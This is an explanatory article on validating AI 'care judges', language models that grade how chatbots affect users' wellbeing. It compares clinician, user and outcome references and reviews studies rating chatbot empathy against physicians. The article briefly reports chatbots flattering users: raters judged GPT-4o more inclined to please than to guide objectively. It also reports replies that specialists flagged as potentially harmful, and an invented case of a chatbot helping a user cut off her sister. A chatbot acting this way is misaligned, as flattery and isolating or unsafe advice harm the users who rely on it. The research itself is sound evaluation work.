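# Validating AI care judges against clinicians, users and downstream outcomes

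## What an AI care judge is and what validating it means

An AI care judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades how well a chatbot looked after the person it talked to. The judge takes no part in the conversation, but reads the text and assesses the chatbot's effect on the user's wellbeing or safety. For example, it may assess whether the chatbot responded to a hint of suicidal thinking or drew a lonely user further away from friends. Care judges are one form of what researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge".

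The main reason to use an AI judge is that human reading is slow. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that rating 1,000 short conversations, each with ten alternative replies, takes experts roughly 80 to 170 hours, or five to ten minutes per conversation. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), Mock, Chen and colleagues had a judge grade 32,555 conversations, most of them far longer. Even at five to ten minutes each, a clinician would have needed about 2,700 to 5,400 hours.

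Validating a care judge means checking that its verdicts are right. This requires a reference standard, meaning the verdicts or measurements that count as correct. The three candidates for care are expert clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, users' own assessments of them, and measurements of what happens in users' lives afterwards. These references can disagree about a single conversation, which causes much of the difficulty of validation.

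### From transcript to verdict

A judge grades a conversation using a rubric and a set of instructions. The rubric lists the questions or criteria that a human or a model uses to grade. The instructions describe the model's task and the format of its answer. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a project for testing and training therapy chatbots, the judge receives a complete ten-turn dialogue, a scoring rubric, and sample utterances that illustrate each therapeutic skill. It returns eleven skill scores from 0 to 6, on a scale that psychologists developed for human therapists, and four yes-or-no safety flags.

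Other judges return categories. *SAFE-Teen*, which tests how chatbots treat users aged 13 to 17, uses a judge that applies 22 safety criteria one at a time, each to the full transcript. Where a criterion applies, the judge rates the chatbot's response as a pass, a partial or a fail, and "partial" means that the chatbot handled one part adequately but missed another important part. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) breaks its rubric for suicide risk into a flow of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, so that a developer can see which question produced a bad rating. A judge can also choose between two replies, as in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), which compared a judge's preferences with those of six licensed clinicians.

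An AI care judge's verdict depends on its rubric more than it may seem to. In an invented example, Nadia writes to a chatbot late on a Sunday after a quarrel with her sister, who has told their parents that Nadia lost her job. The chatbot tells Nadia that her anger makes sense and drafts a message telling her sister that she wants no further contact, which Nadia sends.

Nadia gives the conversation a thumbs-up. Four clinicians later read the transcript. Two rate it as good support because the chatbot took her distress seriously and helped her act on it. The other two rate it as poor because the chatbot never asked about the sister's side or suggested waiting until morning. Three weeks later, Nadia regrets the message. Her score on a wellbeing questionnaire is the same as it was before the quarrel.

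An AI judge will pass this conversation if the rubric is about acknowledging the user's feelings, but will probably fail it if the rubric is about protecting the user's ties to other people. The judge can reach either verdict without misreading the transcript.

### What developers do with the verdicts

Most judges are used to compare models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) classified 37 of 49 healthcare studies that used judges as evaluation and benchmarking. In *SAFE-Teen*, a recent example, 18 chatbots given no added instructions had failure rates from 14.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 62.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A prompt telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager, and how to keep that teenager safe, cut the overall rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. All of these rates are based on a judge's verdicts. The clinical check on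 that judge covered 30 conversations, each reviewed by three clinicians.

A judge can also act as a filter, grading a drafted reply before the user receives it. The system then sends the reply, blocks it, or passes the case to a human. An error by the judge therefore affects an individual user within seconds. This use looks rare in healthcare so far. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that a judge of any kind had reached production in only one of the 49 studies.

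The third use is in training. Developers write down principles about user wellbeing, such as "support the user's relationships with other people". The model drafts a reply, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten version. Some developers instead train directly on a separate judge's scores. In self-critique, the judge and the chatbot are the same model, and a judge that shares its training data with the system it grades tends to share its gaps too. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that agreement statistics cannot distinguish accurate evaluation from shared ignorance.

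A judge may be good enough for one of these jobs and useless for another. Ranking 18 chatbots only requires that errors on single conversations even out to the same degree for every chatbot, whereas a filter has to judge each reply correctly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the assumptions behind using language models as judges, argues for assessing validity and reliability in the context of each application.

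### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when the thing measured hasn't changed. Validity is the degree to which the result means what people take it to mean. A driving test has inter-rater reliability if two examiners in the same car reach the same verdict. It is reliable in another way if a candidate of unchanged ability gets the same result a week later. Neither kind of reliability establishes that people who pass drive safely, which is what a pass is taken to mean.

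Psychologists divide the evidence for validity into several kinds, of which three matter here.

- **Content validity** concerns coverage. A driving test that never leaves an empty car park omits most of what driving consists of.
- **Criterion validity** is how well the score tracks an outside measure of the thing it is meant to indicate. For the driving test, that could be accidents in the first two years after passing.
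- **Construct validity** is the broadest of them: whether the score reflects the ability to drive safely, and not something that happens to travel with it, such as calm nerves or knowing the examiner's usual route.

All three kinds of validity apply to a care judge. Content validity depends on the rubric, which clinicians can do much to improve before any judge runs. For *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians set out what a chatbot should and should not do across 72 initial scenarios, and the team condensed their answers into criteria, which it revised over 11 rounds of review. Criterion validity depends on whether users whose conversations scored well fared better afterwards. Construct validity depends on whether the verdict reflects care itself rather than a polite tone or a long answer.

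*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide for people who use language models as judges, borrows a scheme from the social sciences that shows where a measurement can go wrong. It starts with a background concept, here "care", which covers everything people might mean by the word. Researchers narrow this to a definition, such as "the reply leaves the user safe and no more isolated than before". The judge with its rubric is the indicator for that definition and produces the scores. The scores are valid if researchers can interpret them meaningfully in relation to the definition. A better judge model would not settle a disagreement over the definition, which may be what divided the clinicians in Nadia's case. Two of them may have taken "care" to mean emotional support, while two took it to include her relationship with her sister.

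### How a reliable judge can be wrong

Suppose a judge passes every reply that expresses sympathy and fails all others. Out of 100 invented conversations, 20 left the user worse off. Sympathy appears in 90 of the 100, including 16 of the harmful 20. The judge gives the same verdicts every time it is run, so its reliability is perfect. But it catches only 4 of the 20 harmful conversations and wrongly fails 6 harmless ones. It is therefore right 78 times out of 100, while a judge that passed everything would be right 80 times.

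Real judges can show a milder form of the same fault. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit preserves the relevant meaning and to change it when a small edit alters that meaning. Across four domains, the seven judges tested scored 0.945 on the first condition and 0.319 on the second. They detected edits that made a claim broader but largely missed edits that made it more committed. If care judges share this weakness, then in a case like Nadia's they might give the same grade to "I need some time" and "I never want to hear from you again." Those drafts differ mainly in commitment, and that difference is central to the conversation.

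Badawi and colleagues studied judges in mental health. Four AI judges and three human experts with psychiatric training scored the same replies from 1 to 5. On empathy, the judges ranked the competing chatbots in much the same order as the experts did. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the items rated and not from the raters, was between 0.84 and 0.91 in the version that ignores differences in overall level. But all four judges scored replies higher than the experts did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on average. If a filter lets through any reply that a judge scores at least 4.5, a reply that deserves a 4.0 could pass on every run.

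Those correlations also use each chatbot's average over many conversations, so they support using the judge to rank chatbots but provide little evidence of how well it scores single replies. Even for ranking, the correlations are uncertain because each judge ranked only nine chatbots. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 95% interval ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

Running the judge again does not expose errors like these. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested judges on simulated conversations about suicide risk. The judges scored 0.92 to 0.98 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, where 1 is perfect, but caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians had placed in the most harmful category. The researchers needed an outside comparison, in this case the clinicians' ratings, to find the missed cases.

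### Three references for the same conversation

Users can rate a conversation immediately and judge it again later. The two judgments need separate rows because the consequences of the conversation occur between them.

| Reference | What it observes | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings | The transcript, read with professional training | As soon as clinicians have read it, even before a chatbot's release | The user's life outside the transcript, and whatever happens next |
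| User's immediate rating | How the conversation felt to the person it was for | During the conversation or just after | Consequences, and harm that the user does not recognise |
| User's later judgment | The same person's view once consequences have begun to show | Weeks or months later | Users who do not answer, and details that memory has altered |
| Outcomes | A measured change in the user's life or health | Weeks or months later | Whether this conversation caused the change, and anything the instrument does not measure |

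Suppose a care judge passes Nadia's conversation. Her thumbs-up matches that verdict, but her view three weeks later contradicts it. The clinicians are tied, so a majority rule gives no answer. Her unchanged questionnaire score is the hardest to interpret. The message may have done no harm, or it may have done harm that the score doesn't show, either because the questionnaire has no question about sisters or because her relief at ending the quarrel offset the loss. One conversation may also be too small to shift a general wellbeing score over three weeks in which many other things happened.

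Researchers often have to choose a reference based on availability rather than merit. Many care judges grade conversations with a simulated user, a language model playing a person who seeks help, which lets researchers test a chatbot on dangerous topics without putting anyone at risk. All the conversations in *SAFE-Teen* use simulated teenagers. They have no life after the conversation in which to regret it or show its effects, so clinicians are the only one of the three references available.

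### What researchers check judges against in practice

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the field. It is a scoping review, so it maps existing research without pooling the results into a single estimate. The reviewers searched five databases for work from January 2023 to February 2026 and kept 134 studies: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Many of the judges grade diagnoses or summaries of medical records and so are not care judges, but 18 of the studies deal with mental and behavioural health, and the rubrics across the collection include empathy, emotional fit, safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies.

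Validation in this literature mostly means comparison with experts. The reviewers recorded whether each study had compared its judge directly with expert human ratings, but their published coding scheme has no such field for patients' own judgments or health outcomes. They charted raw agreement with experts from 13 studies (median 0.83), kappa from 10 (median 0.78) and correlations from 13 (median 0.69). Kappa measures agreement on categories, corrected for chance. These figures cover at most 36 of the 134 studies, though others reported different statistics. Correlations for open-ended counselling, the task closest to care, were towards the low end.

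Many judges are checked less thoroughly or not at all. In the smaller review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 13 of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. The way experts' verdicts are combined can also change the result a great deal. Li, Li and colleagues cite a study in which the same verdicts from a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

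Some papers treat agreement with clinicians as a form of validity. Belli and colleagues, for example, use the term "(criterion) validity" for the question of how far automated judges can replace human ones. The term is defensible if everyone already accepts clinicians' ratings as the measure of what is being judged. A laboratory method may have that standing for a blood test, but nothing has it yet for care. A clinician who rates Nadia's transcript is judging the same text that the judge model received, with no more information about the sister or the following three weeks.

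In terms of the driving test, this amounts to checking one examiner against a more senior one. The check is useful because the senior examiner has seen many more drivers and will catch plain mistakes, but it doesn't use the accident records. Badawi and colleagues are more cautious and treat their experts' ratings as a baseline, not as absolute ground truth. Even if a judge matches clinicians' ratings of transcripts perfectly, researchers still need to test whether those ratings predict how users fare.

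## Reader ratings: the studies that found chatbots more empathic than physicians

Most checks on care judges compare them with people who read transcripts. The best-known ratings of this kind come from studies in which readers scored a chatbot's reply and a physician's reply to the same question, and usually rated the chatbot's as more empathic. Such ratings are easy to collect, so developers may want to use them as a reference standard. The conclusions they can support depend on who the readers were, what they read and whose replies were compared with the chatbot's.

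### 195 questions from a public forum

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers answer. Moderators verify the credentials of users who say they are health professionals. The researchers randomly selected 195 questions from October 2022 that a physician had answered. In late December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they entered each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, then running on GPT-3.5, and saved the reply.

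Three evaluators judged each exchange, which gave 585 evaluations. They read the question and both replies in random order, without knowing who had written which. The researchers had cut phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Each evaluator chose the better reply, then scored both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The researchers averaged the three evaluators' scores for each reply.

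| Measure | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations preferring this reply | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Mean empathy score (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Replies scoring 4 or more for empathy | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean quality score (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Replies scoring 4 or more for quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Mean length in words | 211 | 52 |

One questioner had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that the person would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear what had happened, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, and listed the symptoms that would need medical attention. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply, and they scored it 4.67 for empathy, compared with 2.33 for the physician's.

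The evaluators in this study were licensed health professionals, in fields from paediatrics to oncology. Retellings often wrongly say that patients or ordinary readers found the chatbot kinder, but no patients rated the replies. All five evaluators were also co-authors, which the paper lists among its limitations. The blinding hid the labels, but an evaluator who had read a few dozen pairs could probably have guessed which reply was the chatbot's from its length and orderliness.

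### The replication with online participants

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had lay readers rate the original replies to 65 of the same questions. Of 2,484 people recruited online in the United States, 1,454 passed the attention checks. Each read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. Like the health professionals in the earlier study, lay readers rated the chatbot's replies as more empathic, but the gap of 0.65 points was less than half the professionals' 1.5.

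The researchers also varied who they said had written each reply. Some participants read a chatbot's reply labeled as a physician's, and others read a physician's reply labeled as a chatbot's.

| Mean empathy score | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's text | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's text | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Believing that a physician had written the reply raised its empathy rating by 0.25 to 0.35 points. The chatbot's text scored about one point higher than the physician's under either label. The chatbot's text labeled as a physician's scored highest, and ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

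Ruben and colleagues had eleven research assistants code the replies for 13 features on a three-point scale, to find out what readers might be responding to. The assistants did not know that chatbots were involved. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot's replies also showed more active listening than the physicians' (2.41 against 1.56), encouragement to follow up (2.71 against 1.61) and validation of the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19). They were less directive and used the same amount of medical jargon.

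Groups of these features accounted for 62% of the variation in empathy ratings among physicians' replies, but only 22% among the chatbot's. This may be because nearly all of the chatbot's replies contain the expected phrases, and a feature that hardly varies can't explain why one reply scores higher than another. A judge that uses a checklist of warm phrases may therefore separate curt replies from considerate ones but still be of little use for comparing chatbots.

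### What a standardised mean difference of 0.87 means

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and health professionals. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher. The reviewers could pool 13 of the studies, which gave a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

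A standardised mean difference is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. It lets researchers combine studies that used different rating scales, such as five-point and ten-point scales. If human replies average 3.0 and the standard deviation is 1 point, a difference of 0.87 puts the chatbot's average at 3.87. The two sets of scores still overlap a good deal. If both follow bell curves of the same width, a random chatbot reply would outscore a random human reply about 73% of the time, the figure Howcroft and colleagues also give.

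Results varied widely between studies, from −0.99, in favour of dermatologists, to 2.08, in favour of chatbots, for replies to patients' complaints. Ayers et al. was near the top at 1.91. I², a measure of inconsistency between studies, was 97%, so chance explains almost none of the variation. A hospital therefore could not use the pooled figure to predict how its own staff would compare with a chatbot.

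A second meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02. This is weak confirmation because the review uses several of the same studies as the first, including Ayers et al. It also mislabels 9.8, the best-known result from Ayers et al., as an odds ratio. That figure is the ratio of the two percentages, 45.1 and 4.6, and the odds ratio would be about 17.

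All the studies in the larger review used models that have since been superseded, but the advantage over forum physicians has persisted with newer ones. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors gave mostly favourable ratings to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on health questions from Reddit. In nine of the ten areas covered, at least 45% of the ratings of physicians' replies were unfavourable. Newer models are not necessarily more empathic, since GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on empathy.

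### Where the result failed or reversed

Both exceptions in the review by Howcroft and colleagues were dermatology studies. In one, coders counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in transcripts and found more in total from clinicians than from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, although the model expressed compassion more often. In the other, physicians rated dermatologists as more empathic than ChatGPT. Raters who weren't physicians also rated dermatologists higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

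Raters can also find a chatbot more empathic than physicians but prefer the physicians' replies overall. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared replies to 239 questions about autism on a Chinese consultation platform. Three senior physicians gave ChatGPT 3.64 for empathy and the platform's physicians 3.13. They chose the platform physician's reply as the best in 46.9% of evaluations and ChatGPT's in 34.9%. The rest went to ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model whose empathy score was no better than the physicians'.

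The most awkward result for anyone who wants a single reference standard comes from cancer care. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 message exchanges between patients with cancer and 17 oncologists, and had GPT-4 answer the same patients. Three oncologists and a panel of 20 patients in treatment for cancer then rated both sets of replies without knowing the source. The published counts give these average empathy scores on the five-point scale:

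| Type of message | Raters | Physicians' replies | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 2.48 | 4.01 |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Patients | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Deciding on treatment | Oncologists | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Deciding on treatment | Patients | 3.94 | 2.56 |

The oncologists thought the chatbot more empathic in both kinds of exchange. The patients saw almost no difference when the message explained something, but they found the physicians much more empathic when a treatment decision was at stake. Bai and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's long replies gave the oncologists a false sense of empathy and made patients search for the key information. Another explanation is that the physicians already knew many of these patients and could draw on their history, which the chatbot often lacked. The panel was also small for the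 workload, as each member had to rate about 425 exchanges.

Patients sometimes rate chatbots above physicians, however. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) asked 64 patients in Germany to rate replies to 100 questions from a public website. The patients rated ChatGPT's replies higher than those of the website's expert physicians for both empathy (4.18 to 2.70) and usefulness (4.04 to 2.98).

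In the same study, the patients' scores were a poor guide to safety. Sixteen of ChatGPT's 100 replies were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one of three specialists, mostly because the advice would lead to too much or too little treatment. The specialists scored these replies lower for usefulness and correctness, but the patients rated them as highly as the rest for both empathy and usefulness. Only one of the 16 was flagged by a second specialist, so some of the flags may have been matters of opinion. The specialists flagged the physicians' replies more often than ChatGPT's.

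### Why the ratings are hard to interpret

In all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, proxy raters scored empathy by judging replies written for someone else. This includes the patients in Germany, who read strangers' questions. Unlike someone who has just splashed bleach in an eye, a proxy rater has time to appreciate a well-organised reply.

Proxies also disagree with one another in ways that are hard to predict. In a lupus study that the reviewers describe, rheumatologists scored ChatGPT's Chinese-language replies 0.48 points above their colleagues' on a scale from 0 to 10, while patients saw no reliable difference. For English-language replies, patients scored ChatGPT 1.32 points higher, while rheumatologists saw no advantage.

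Nearly all of these studies also used isolated written replies. Of the 195 exchanges in Ayers et al., 182 had a single answer from a physician. Ruben and colleagues excluded replies that asked the patient for more information, because these implied further conversation. That is reasonable in an experiment on single replies, but a careful clinician should often ask a question first. The professionals were answering their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 reviewed studies. One study used live conversations at a working hospital reception, but its raters still scored a written transcript.

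Length is an easier problem to address. Ayers and colleagues checked its influence by looking only at the longer physician replies. The preference for the chatbot weakened but remained, with evaluators choosing it in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's reply was above the median length and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. But this check didn't come close to matching the lengths, because the longest quarter of physician replies started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's had 168 words or more.

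Studies that accounted for reply length had mixed results. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) controlled for length in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, in which six oncology physicians rated replies to 200 questions. Howcroft and colleagues report that all three chatbots still scored higher than the physicians on empathy. In a study of breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher than the surgical staff's, but its brief replies did not. That study was small and could easily have missed a real difference. Length probably explains some but not all of the chatbots' advantage.

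The physicians in the comparison group were unpaid volunteers answering strangers on r/AskDocs, so it is not surprising that coders thought they seemed hurried. Ruben and colleagues warn that these replies are unlikely to show how physicians write to their own patients. The study by He and colleagues used a paid platform and found an empathy gap of about half a point, compared with 1.5 points in the study by Ayers and colleagues. The two studies also differ in language, specialty and model, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to payment alone.

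In professional settings, physicians can outrank chatbots on other qualities too. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), health professionals asked the questions about medicines, and evaluators rated the physicians' information well above ChatGPT's. Factual errors were three to eight times as common in ChatGPT's answers.

However, readers sometimes rate AI replies higher even against a better comparison group. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), some of the human replies came from trained crisis responders, and outside readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate.

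The scales are crude. Fourteen of the 15 reviewed studies measured empathy with an unvalidated method, most often a single question. Some of those questions covered two things at once, such as "empathy or bedside manner" or, in the study by Armbruster and colleagues, how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was. A friendly reply can miss the point of a question. Ruben and colleagues add that lay people tend to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the relationship, while physicians put more weight on their own emotional experience. Lay people and physicians could therefore give the same rating for different reasons.

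The exception used the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale, a validated ten-item questionnaire, and found a standardised difference of only 0.15, or 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. The study used just four patient emails, and the questionnaire was designed for consultations, so this result is not enough to conclude that the advantage disappears when empathy is measured with a proper scale. The small difference still raises the question of how much of the usual gap is empathy and how much is a general liking for the reply.

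Finally, blinded ratings seldom match ordinary use, since most people who talk to a chatbot know that it is one. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies. Participants who believed that a human had replied found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive afterwards, than those who believed that an AI had. The effect held across models, reply lengths and delays, and came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also rated the reply lower.

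Medical advice shows a similar penalty. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), readers rated advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when it was labeled as coming from a human than when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from a human working with AI was rated no more empathic than advice labeled as AI. The chatbots' pooled advantage is 0.87, so on average an AI label would reduce their lead without removing it. However, the two figures come from different experiments, and in some settings the lead may be small enough for a label to remove it.

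### What a better design can repair

Several of these problems have known remedies. Researchers can match the replies for length, recruit clinicians who are paid and have the patient's records, use a validated scale, show raters whole conversations, and tell them truthfully who wrote each reply. They can also have the people who asked the questions rate the answers, so that the study measures users' own judgments rather than those of proxies.

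Other problems affect any rating of text. Readers see the advice but not what the person did with it, and most can't tell whether the advice was correct. Better scales would not have helped the German patients judge correctness. To assess one of the flagged replies, they needed to know that gallstones above 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

Readers also can't tell from a message's text whether anyone is responsible for it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, distinguish empathic wording from accountable care, in which an identifiable professional remains responsible for the advice. Two identical messages can differ in this respect if one comes from a clinic that will phone the next day and the other from a service that will not.

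### Chatbots against the best of the crowd

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday advice, used a better human comparison than replies from hurried volunteers. The study took 50 requests for help from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about building self-discipline, after screening out crises and other sensitive posts. For each request, it compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the comment that had the most votes and another high-ranking comment from the same thread.

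The 161 raters were online workers who reported jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources or counselling. The researchers call them experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply. The raters did not know the sources of the replies, and they preferred both models' replies to the top-voted comment. They found the models' replies clearer, more supportive, better tailored to the person and more likely to work. The models' lead was even larger when the raters ranked the replies by their likely benefit over several months.

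So the chatbots' advantage does not come only from comparison with careless answers. But those rankings of long-term benefit are forecasts by strangers who read one reply and never learned what happened. Kumar and colleagues did not assess the safety of the advice. Raters also scored GPT-4o higher than GPT-5 on almost every quality, but judged it slightly more inclined to please the person than to give objective guidance. This is worrying for a care judge because raters may reward a habit that the judge should catch.

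A second experiment, with 49 raters, also bears on the effect of length. A model revised the top-voted human comments in two ways. When it revised them freely, their average length rose from 113 words to 317, and this version ranked first of four overall. The version that ranked last stayed at about 120 words, because the model was following tight instructions drawn from raters' feedback. The longer comments had room for more useful content as well as more padding, so the result doesn't settle what the raters were rewarding.

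### The case for taking perceived empathy seriously

Some researchers think these objections miss the point. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a view of empathy that starts from the recipient. On this view, whether a chatbot feels anything matters less than whether the recipient feels cared for, comforted and understood. Feeling heard is a benefit even if nothing else in the recipient's life changes. A chatbot also doesn't tire of listening, is available at any hour and is more consistent than a person.

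Defenders can add that for someone who posts on a forum or messages a clinic, the written reply is all the care they get that evening. Howcroft and colleagues similarly note that practitioners increasingly communicate with patients by text alone. If the alternative is a two-line answer or none, a reader's judgment that the longer reply is kinder seems relevant.

Experiments with labelled replies also give chatbots some support. In those by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose between a deck of cards marked "human" and one marked "AI", then got a real reply from that source. They chose humans more often, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose them, even though they knew the source. However, people rated only the sources they had chosen, so those who are fond of chatbots will have supplied more of the AI ratings. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than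 expert humans* summarises an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by assigning the replies. With accurate labels, recipients in that experiment felt equally heard by the AI and by humans, so the AI lost its lead.

The defenders are right that perceived empathy is worth measuring, and it is part of what a text-only service provides. Their argument is strongest for ratings by recipients, but most ratings in this literature come from onlookers. The argument also covers only part of care. The German patients may well have felt real comfort from the flagged replies, but that would not have made the advice safer. Outcome data are needed to establish whether empathy ratings go along with better results in therapy.

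### Using these ratings to check a judge

A developer could test a care judge by counting how often it picks the same reply as the evaluator in the 585 evaluations in Ayers et al. The evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply about 79% of the time, and the spread of lengths suggests that this reply was the longer one in nearly every pair. A judge that always picked the longer reply would therefore agree with the evaluators close to 79% of the time. If a real judge reached 79% agreement, its choices might depend on what the replies said or only on their length. The developer would need pairs of similar length to find out.

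If the developer uses replies of matched length from several sources and a validated scale, high agreement between the judge's scores and readers' ratings would support the fairly narrow claim that the judge predicts how empathic a certain kind of reader finds a written reply. That is enough to compare the tone of two drafts of a message to a patient. It might also justify a filter that sends curt drafts back for rewriting, if the judge's scores match readers' ratings on single replies as well as on averages.

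The claim doesn't carry over from one kind of reader to another. A judge that matched the oncologists in the study by Bai and colleagues would rate the chatbot ahead on messages about treatment decisions, where the study's patients rated it far behind. The claim also doesn't cover safety. A judge that matched Armbruster and colleagues' patients perfectly would give the 16 flagged replies the same high marks as the others. To catch those replies, the reference standard has to come from people who know the field and have instructions to look for harm as well as warmth.

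## Getting clinician ratings that can serve as a reference

Clinicians are the usual reference for a care judge, but a clinical licence doesn't guarantee that a person's ratings can serve as one. If one clinician calls a conversation best practice and another calls it dangerous, no judge can match both, and agreement with either would be little evidence that the judge is accurate. Researchers therefore have to establish how far clinicians agree with one another before comparing a judge with them.

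Two teams collected clinician ratings in 2026, and the clinicians agreed far more in one study than in the other. To validate VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, and their ratings had a chance-corrected reliability of 0.77. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. Their ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where anything below 0.40 is poor under the guidelines the researchers used. Both teams trained their raters, gave them a written rubric and had them rate alone, so a developer who copies those steps could get either result.

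### Choosing the conversations

The conversations clinicians rate have to include enough examples of the situations the judge will face, and a general health benchmark may not. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, and identified 332 about mental health. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of these (about 89 conversations), suicidal crises 4.5% (about 15) and psychosis 0.9% (about 3). Even if clinicians agreed on all 332, three conversations would be too few to show how reliably they rate responses about psychosis.

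Teams that simulate their conversations can set the mix themselves. For the VERA-MH validation, clinicians wrote ten user profiles, which ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk and from open disclosure to vague hints. The researchers ran each profile with three models playing the user and three chatbots replying, which produced the 90 conversations. They capped each one at 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the rating time even. Every conversation ended with the chatbot's turn so that the chatbot could respond to anything the user disclosed late.

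The set of replies needs poor ones as well as good ones. When nearly all the replies are of similar quality, reliability statistics can be low even if raters seldom differ by much. The set also needs replies from more than one chatbot, because high agreement on one chatbot's replies may not carry over to another's. Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists disagreed most about how well replies made the limits of AI clear when rating GPT-5, but most about empathy when rating Grok-4. In practice sessions for the VERA-MH study, clinicians were less consistent when a chatbot wrote long replies that did several things at once.

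### Preparing the rubric and the raters

The VERA-MH rubric has five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects signs of suicide risk, confirms the risk by asking about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of an AI. Each dimension gets one of four ratings: "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

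Clinicians filled in a form of 30 specific items with definitions, and the most serious problem they found in each dimension determined its rating, so they did not have to form an overall impression. For example, if a user hints at suicide and the chatbot never clarifies whether they are safe, it is rated "high potential for harm" on the dimension of confirming risk, however kind its replies are. In the later version that Belli and colleagues describe, the questions in each dimension come in order of severity. The first "yes" determines the rating, and the rater skips the remaining questions in that dimension.

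Recruiting people to write and apply such a rubric takes some effort. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock and colleagues received more than 100 applications from clinicians, interviewed 19 and hired seven after a paid trial in which candidates drafted scenarios and reviewed one another's. Five more joined through earlier collaborations. The 12 had 2 to 26 years of experience, in settings from schools to inpatient wards.

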